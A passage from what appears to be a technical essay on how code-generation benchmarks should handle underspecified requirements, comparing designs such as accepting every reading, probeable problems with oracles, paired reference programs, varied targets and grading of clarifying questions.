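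One could reasonably object that these failures are not bad luck. Issues in real projects are rarely complete, and programmers learn the rest from the code by looking at how the project names its functions, which errors it raises and how it treats similar cases. Epoch AI describes the set-up of SWE-bench Verified as realistic because models get the codebase and the issue, as a maintainer would. On this view, an agent that misses a convention used throughout the project has done poor work and should fail the test.

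The objection is right about details that the repository settles. Zhang and colleagues accept it in their audit and count a test as faulty only if passing it requires information that is in neither the issue nor the repository. OpenAI gave the agents in its July audit access to the code for the same reason. The examples above differ a good deal by this standard:

| Detail that the tests require | Could a programmer find it? |
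|---|---|
| A name that follows the project's usual pattern | Yes, in similar code |
| A warning in the exact words of the scikit-learn test | No, the wording comes from the pull request |
| A new function called `get_annotation` | No, it's one name among many suitable ones |
| "0-0-0" for an impossible date | No, the existing code suggests a different result |

Following the repository can even cause the failure, as the last row shows. Django's date selector already returned the submitted values for other invalid dates, so an agent that copied this behaviour would stop the crash but fail the test. In another Django task, the task was to make a length limit appear in a web form again. Many agents stored the limit as the string '255', as Django's own text field does, but the test requires the integer 255. Both produce the same web page. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the test to check the page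 instead, 22 of the 23 patches they reran passed.

Their two judges didn't see the repositories, so some of their flags may concern conventions that an agent could have found. The judges in the SWE-Gym audit did see the relevant code, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed each suspected error by running an alternative fix that the tests rejected. Even so, they found faulty tests in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%). Two of the researchers independently checked 45 suspect tests without knowing the verdicts, and both agreed in 33 cases that neither the issue nor the repository settled the detail being tested. The 55% figure doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had screened, but it shows that many such details remain unsettled even with access to the code.

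For small tasks such as MBPP 294, the model has no repository to consult, only the description and general programming habits, and neither suggests ignoring decimals.

Programmers on real projects also get a chance to correct a wrong guess. OpenAI points out that issues and pull requests often result from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. If a newcomer to scikit-learn had worded the deprecation warning differently, a maintainer would probably have asked for a change before accepting the code, but a benchmark agent that words it differently fails the task.

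## How can an evaluation keep lucky and unlucky guesses out of the score?

An evaluator can grade programs for an incomplete requirement in at least five ways. The table shows how each would treat Copilot's program for the running example. The program returns None when it finds no positive integer, and the first index when there is a tie.

| Design | Result for Copilot's program |
|---|---|
| Accept all eight readings | Correct |
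| Use only the contest's target | Wrong on both open points |
| Compare with reference programs | Labelled "None" and "first", without a pass or fail |
| Make each of the eight readings the target in turn | Correct for one target out of eight |
| Grade the questions as well as the code | Asked neither of the two necessary questions |

### Accepting every reasonable reading

In 2024, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues turned MBPP problems into MBUPP, a benchmark with several sets of tests per task, in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*. One MBPP task is to find sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. The original tests check for the text 'Found a match!', which the description never mentions. A programmer could just as well write a function that returns True or False, one that filters a list of strings, or one that extracts the matching text.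 MBUPP has a set of tests for each of these, and a program counts as correct if it passes every test in at least one set.

To find the alternatives, Uniyal and colleagues had a model write several programs per task, then read the ones that failed. If a program did what the description asked but in a different form, they added a set of tests for that form and looked for other tasks where the same variation made sense. Each task ended up with four to five sets of tests on average. They also rewrote the descriptions to remove ambiguity and any instructions that the tests don't check.

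The next table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in 25 attempts, working from the description alone.

| Model | Original MBPP | Extra test sets | Extra test sets and new descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66 | 90 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 92 | 94 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68 | 86 | 88 |
| Phi | 58 | 80 | 84 |
| Mistral | 50 | 66 | 62 |

Adding test sets raised every score by 16 to 24 points, so the original tests had rejected many acceptable programs. GPT-4o went from ten points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo to two points behind. But every score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a sample of only 50 tasks, so the two-point gap would be a single task.

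Most of the added sets cover the form of a function, such as argument order or whether it returns a list or a tuple. They rarely cover its behaviour, such as how it handles a missing value or a tie. The method also depends on someone thinking of each alternative. The sets came partly from models' own programs, so a model that tends to choose different defaults could still fail for a reasonable interpretation that nobody had added.

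For the running example, an evaluator would need eight sets of tests, and a third open point with two options would make it sixteen. Requiring a program to pass one whole set keeps out inconsistent programs. If the evaluator instead listed the acceptable answers for each input separately, a program that returned the first index for [3, 1, 1] and the last for [2, 2] would pass, although it follows no single tie-break rule.

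An easier method is to omit tests on points the prompt leaves open. The audit in *TestJack*, which uses extra tests to find wrong programs that a benchmark has accepted, does something similar. It doesn't count a failed test against a program if the prompt never states the requirement and most models with passing solutions ignore it. Because this rule partly defines ambiguity by what models do, it could also excuse a mistake that most of them share. In the running example, omitting every list without positive integers would also let a program that runs forever on [0] pass.

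Accepting every reading of the requirements measures programming skill without rewarding or punishing guesses. This suits users who don't care how the program handles what the requirements leave open. For users who do care, the score is too high, because a program that returns an unrequested -(len(x) + 1) gets the same score as one that returns what the user wanted.

### Choosing targets that convention doesn't predict

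Pawagi and Kumar took the opposite approach in their student contest, which used tasks they call Probeable Problems. Each task combines an incomplete requirement with an oracle, a program that shows the desired output for any input the contestant enters. Before the contest, they checked that GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT-3.5 and Codeium all failed to solve the problems from the incomplete requirements, so a correct solution was unlikely to come from a tool's defaults alone.

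The results cover 67 students in 26 groups, who had 90 minutes for five problems and could use any AI tool. On average, a group's programs handled 3.88 of the 19 missing details. The table shows the percentage of submissions that handled each type of missing detail.

| Problem | Definition | Behaviour on certain inputs | Return type | Tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of the smallest positive integer | – | 30 | – | 26 |
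| First positive integer in a string | 12 | 0 | 59 | – |
| Integer that appears least often | – | – | – | 57 |
| Best days to buy and sell a stock | 46 | 7 | 73 | 0 |
| Reordering numbers around a given number | 0 | 0 | – | – |

These figures come from a chart. The paper's text swaps the two figures in the first row and gives 54% instead of 57% for the third problem.

Return types were the easiest to get right, probably because one question to the oracle shows whether the answer is a list or a tuple. Success on tie-breaks depended on how unusual the rule was. More than half of the submissions returned the smallest of several equally rare integers, but some may have done so by luck, since a program that checks the values in ascending order settles the tie this way. Only about a quarter chose the largest index in the running example. No submission found the stock problem's rule, which is to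 prefer the shortest time between buying and selling, and then the earliest sale.

A submission could also get the simplest input right without following the general rule. In the running example, 63% of submissions were right for the empty list, but only 26% to 30% were right for all lists without positive integers. The desired output for the empty list is the conventional -1, so contestants or their AI tools may have assumed it. In the problem about strings, 59% of submissions were right for the empty string, but none were right for the whole class of inputs.

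People could correct the code in the contest, so its scores don't measure the AI tools alone. The scores were also low partly because of the time limit. Pawagi and Kumar concluded that the problems were too hard for the time available.

The course at the University of Auckland is better evidence of whether people can discover unusual targets. Denny and colleagues added three Probeable Problems to weekly labs in a course with 1,028 students, who sent the oracle 44,068 inputs, or probes. Students could probe without penalty but lost a few points for each incorrect program. Of the attempts analyzed, 94% ended with a correct program on the first problem, 87% on the second and 89% on the third. The students had more help than the contestants, because after a failed submission they could see the first test it had failed.

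Fewer than 2% of all attempts consisted of one correct program and no probes. Denny and colleagues excluded these attempts because they thought it implausible that they were honest. Even if all of them were honest, students rarely got the targets right on the first try without probing, so a high score on these problems is good evidence that the student found the missing details.

The course also recorded when students sent probes. On all three problems, more than half of the students who went on to fail the course submitted code before sending a probe. Among students with an A, the figure was 5.1% on the first problem and 2.4% on the third. This doesn't prove that probing helped, as stronger students may probe more. But an evaluator could record the same information for a coding agent, with a small penalty for each probe and a large one for each failed program.

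Choosing targets that existing tools miss can make those tools' scores too low. Suppose a tool chooses at random between two equally likely options on each of 100 tasks. In one run, it will miss the target on about 50. If the evaluator keeps only those 50 and uses the same run as the score, the tool gets zero, although it would pass about 25 of them on a second run. A second run doesn't correct the score of a tool that always makes the same choice, because the tool will miss all the kept tasks again, however well it does on a normal mixture of tasks.

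Evaluators in other fields have measured how much this kind of selection lowers scores. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which tests knowledge about Taiwan, kept 1,696 of its 2,665 questions because a group of models found them hard. One model scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the harder questions. When the selection was repeated with one model left out each time, scores fell by 8 to 16 points but the ranking stayed the same.

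The ranking isn't always so stable. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that when two language datasets were reduced to the examples a strong model got wrong, nearly all models scored between 35% and 45%. With scores that close, a few lucky answers could change a model's rank. The remaining examples could also be especially hard for models related to the one used to select them. Targets chosen because Copilot misses them may therefore put models like Copilot's at a disadvantage.

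The selection can also go out of date. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about law, a filter removed questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% from the answer options alone. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the remaining questions, also from the options alone. An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by choosing unusual targets with a fixed rule and testing existing tools only to report how often they guess right.

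### Recording which reading the code follows

With Mitsui's paired reference programs, an evaluation doesn't have to accept either every answer or only one. The separating input shows which of the two readings a generated program follows, and neither reading is treated as the correct one. Each of the 40 tasks also has three or four inputs on which the references should agree, to check that they differ on only one open point.

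For the missing value in the running example, one reference could return -1 and the other None, while both return the first index in a tie. Their outputs would then differ on [0] but should match on [3, 1, 1]. If they don't match there, the references also break ties differently.

Good pairs are expensive to make. Mitsui started with 125 drafts by Claude Sonnet 5 and lost more than two thirds of them:

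| Reason for removal | Drafts removed | Drafts left |
|---|---|---|
| Claude declined to construct an open point | 47 | 78 |
| The references differed where they should have agreed | 10 | 68 |
| The references agreed on the separating input | 4 | 64 |
| One reading was contrived | 10 | 54 |
| The separating input broke a condition in the description | 4 | 50 |
| The description already settled the point | 4 | 46 |
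| The description pointed out the gap | 3 | 43 |
| The two references didn't cover the natural readings | 3 | 40 |

One contrived draft, which joined the elements of a tuple, returned 1 for an empty tuple, where a programmer would expect an empty string or 0. The last row comes from a later repair. On eight tasks, programs that models wrote without guidance matched neither reference, so Mitsui inspected the references, fixed five tasks and removed three. Changing a benchmark after seeing results is risky, but the reason for inspecting a task didn't depend on any method's score.

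The 40 remaining tasks cover the types of open points unevenly. Sixteen concern boundary values or empty inputs, and none concern rounding.

A single separating input can also give the wrong label. Mitsui classified 703 generated programs twice, once with the benchmark's own input and once with an input that a model had proposed. The labels agreed for 679. Mitsui read the other 24 programs, which came from three tasks:

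- In task 36, one reference had a bug and returned 16 where the answer should be a single digit. Ten programs returned the correct digit, but the model's input gave them the wrong label.
- In task 56, ten programs followed a third reading, which keeps the minus sign of a number and reverses its digits. On -9, they looked the same as one of the references. On -1, they matched neither.
- In task 5, four programs didn't handle negative numbers at all. For -3 they happened to return 0, which one reference does on purpose. For -2 they crashed, which looked like a deliberate error.

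These 24 cases are 3.4% of the programs, but that isn't the error rate. Both inputs may have been wrong in the same way on other programs, which Mitsui didn't read.

In the running example, a program that always returns -2 can match the contest version by accident on [0], but not on [0, -1], where the contest version returns -3. Two submissions in the contest got the tie in [1, 1] right by coincidence and were otherwise wrong. Pawagi and Kumar noticed because they tested each missing detail separately with Hypothesis, a tool that generates many inputs of a given kind. Combining generated inputs with paired references would reveal most accidental matches, although it wouldn't reveal a bug in a reference.

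With enough inputs and a stated target, this design measures the match rate directly. It doesn't show whether the model would have followed a different target if the user had wanted one.

### Varying the target

The evaluator can keep the requirement the same, word for word, and change what the simulated user wants. Without clarifying questions, a model has no information about which version the user wants, and this limits its average score.

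Suppose the requirement has *R* readings and the evaluator uses each one as the target equally often. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the model's program follows reading *t*. The model sees the same prompt every time, so these probabilities don't depend on the target. When the target is *t*, the program can pass only if it follows *t*. Its average score is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R} p_t \le \frac{1}{R}$$

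With one open point that has two options, *R* is 2 and the average is at most 1/2. With *k* such points, where every combination of options is possible, *R* is 2ᵏ and the average is at most 1/2ᵏ, which is 25% for two points and 12.5% for three. The running example has eight readings, so its limit is also 12.5%, whether the model always follows convention or picks at random.

The limit also applies to a model that has memorized the original solution, because that solution matches only one of the targets. This is an advantage over choosing a single unusual target, which a model may have seen in training. A score above the limit means the model received information about the target, either from an answer or from a leak in the prompt. The limit holds only if the tests distinguish all the readings.

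For a model that never asks, the evaluator can generate one program and grade it against every target, so the only extra work is writing the tests. A model that asks needs a separate run for each target because the answers to its questions differ. To save runs, an evaluator might use only two opposite targets per task, but then the limit is 1/2 however many open points there are. Choosing one target at random per task keeps the limit at 1/2ᵏ on average but adds noise. On 100 tasks with one two-way point each, a model that never asks would get about 50 right with a standard error of 5, so a score of 58 could still be luck.

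The digit-counting problem that Nandan and Kumar used shows the benefit of testing with two targets. The model scored 25 out of 50, which is what it would get by ignoring the corrections. With only the ordinary target, it would have scored 25 out of 25.

The main weakness of this design is that it gives every reading equal weight. If 95% of users want the first index in a tie, a model that always returns it is useful to nearly all of them, but it scores no better here than one that picks a reading at random. Including contrived readings makes the problem worse. The average score shows whether a model adapts to the user, but it's a poor estimate of how many users would be satisfied.

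A model can sometimes adapt to a user without asking a question. In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to "normalize" some data, which could mean rescaling it using its minimum and maximum or expressing each value as a distance from the average. The user's earlier sessions may show which one they mean. The paper's benchmark, CAPA, contains 600 sessions with simulated users who each keep leaving out the same kind of information. The evaluated model sees five completed sessions from a user and then works on five new ones. Xu and colleagues compare its results with and without this history, so a default that was right anyway doesn't count as adaptation.

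### Grading the questions as well as the code

ClarifyCodeBench, which supplies a list of key questions for each incomplete task, also has 80 fully specified tasks. These serve as controls, because a model that asks about everything will also ask about requirements that have no gap. In the *CONTRA* paper, Fang and colleagues use both sets of tasks to measure three things:

- Precision is the share of a model's questions that match a key question it hasn't asked before.
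- Recall is the share of all key questions that the model asks.
- The false-positive rate is the share of fully specified tasks on which the model asks anything.

In the running example, a model that asks about the missing value, ties and the maximum length of the list has 100% recall and 67% precision. Copilot asked nothing, so its recall was zero.

When GPT-5.5 received a simple prompt to ask a question or write code, 59% of the questions it asked were good (precision), but it asked only 15% of the key questions (recall). The next table compares these results with those of two systems that use the same model. ClarifyGPT asks questions when sampled programs disagree, and CONTRA is the new method that Fang and colleagues propose. The question counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

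| Method | Questions asked | Precision | Recall | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 118 | 59.3% | 15.1% | 62.5% |
| ClarifyGPT | 659 | 20.0% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| CONTRA | 339 | 50.1% | 36.7% | 64.6% |

The calculation assumes 463 key questions, because all the reported recall figures fit that number rather than the benchmark's full 690. The pass rates likewise fit 328 tasks, not the full 419, so Fang and colleagues probably scored only part of the benchmark.

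On these numbers, CONTRA asked 170 key questions and GPT-5.5 with the simple prompt asked 70, but CONTRA passed only seven more tasks. Pass@1 therefore barely reflects a large difference in how much missing information the questions uncovered. With the simple prompt, GPT-5.5 must have passed many tasks by relying on defaults, memory, or clues in the remaining text, or because the tests didn't check the missing detail.

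CONTRA includes a test of whether a question matters, which evaluators could use too:

1. A model writes two plausible answers to the question.
2. It writes three programs for each answer, and at least seven inputs that are valid under both.
3. The system runs all six programs on the inputs. An output counts for an answer only if at least two of its three programs agree.
4. The system keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.

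For example, a question might ask what to return when the list has no positive integer, with -1 and None as the possible answers. These answers lead to different outputs on [0], so the system keeps the question. It would drop a question about the list's maximum length, because the answer doesn't change the output. The two-out-of-three rule stops one faulty program from creating a false difference, which is a common problem for ClarifyGPT.

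The test can also drop a question that matters. If the two answers are -1 and -(len(x) + 1), and the only input without a positive integer is the empty list, all six programs return -1 for it. Fang and colleagues note that finding no difference doesn't prove the answers are equivalent. In their experiment with GPT-5 mini, removing this test raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9% but lowered precision from 36.2% to 28.0%.

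The controls matter most when two systems have similar recall. With the model Qwen3.8 27B, the coding agent OpenHands had a recall of 8.4% and Claude Code had 6.3%. But OpenHands asked questions on 26 of the 80 fully specified control tasks, while Claude Code did so on four. A benchmark with only incomplete tasks would not have shown most of this difference.

Grading clarifying questions requires a complete list of the gaps, and annotators can overlook some. A good question about an unlisted gap lowers precision, and the simulated user replies that there is no ambiguity. An evaluator could reduce such errors by running CONTRA's test on the unmatched questions. A question deserves credit if its answer changes the output and the requirement doesn't already settle that answer.

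Huang and colleagues estimate the effect of a user's reply instead of simulating one. In AM-Bench, agents that ask a question get no reply. Huang and colleagues replace the result of each run that contains a question with the agent's average result on the fully specified version of the task. Suppose an agent asks in 30% of its runs and fails all of those, and succeeds in half of the others. Its observed success rate is 35%. If it succeeds in 80% of fully specified runs, the estimate is 35% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%. This method takes few resources, but it assumes that any question recovers all the missing information. In the running example, it would treat a question about ties as if it had also settled the missing value.

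A model could also write the program first and then report what it assumed, which would let the user notice a wrong default but wouldn't correct it. Fang and colleagues tested this with Claude Code on 40 small tasks from real Python projects. Only 2.9% of the decisions in its final replies were reported with the gap, the choice made and an alternative. With a plug-in based on CONTRA, this rose to 46.3%. The same model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the code and judged the reports, so an independent check would be useful.

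### What to report

No single number can separate programming skill, lucky defaults and useful questions. Models A and B from the earlier example both had a pass@1 of 80%, but A never asked and B always did. If A follows the details it receives, its score on complete requirements is 100% and its question recall is 0%. For B, the figures are 80% and 100%. An evaluation with incomplete requirements should therefore report at least the following:

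- **Full-specification score:** pass@1 when the requirement settles every open point. This shows how well the model programs, but Huang and colleagues found that a lead on complete tasks doesn't always carry over to incomplete ones.
- **No-question baseline:** pass@1 on the incomplete requirement when the model can't ask anyone. If the targets vary, the theoretical limit for a model that never asks belongs next to it.
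- **Match rate:** reported with the number of open points behind it and an explanation of who chose the targets and how.
- **Question precision and recall:** both figures, together with the share of fully specified tasks on which the model asked a question.
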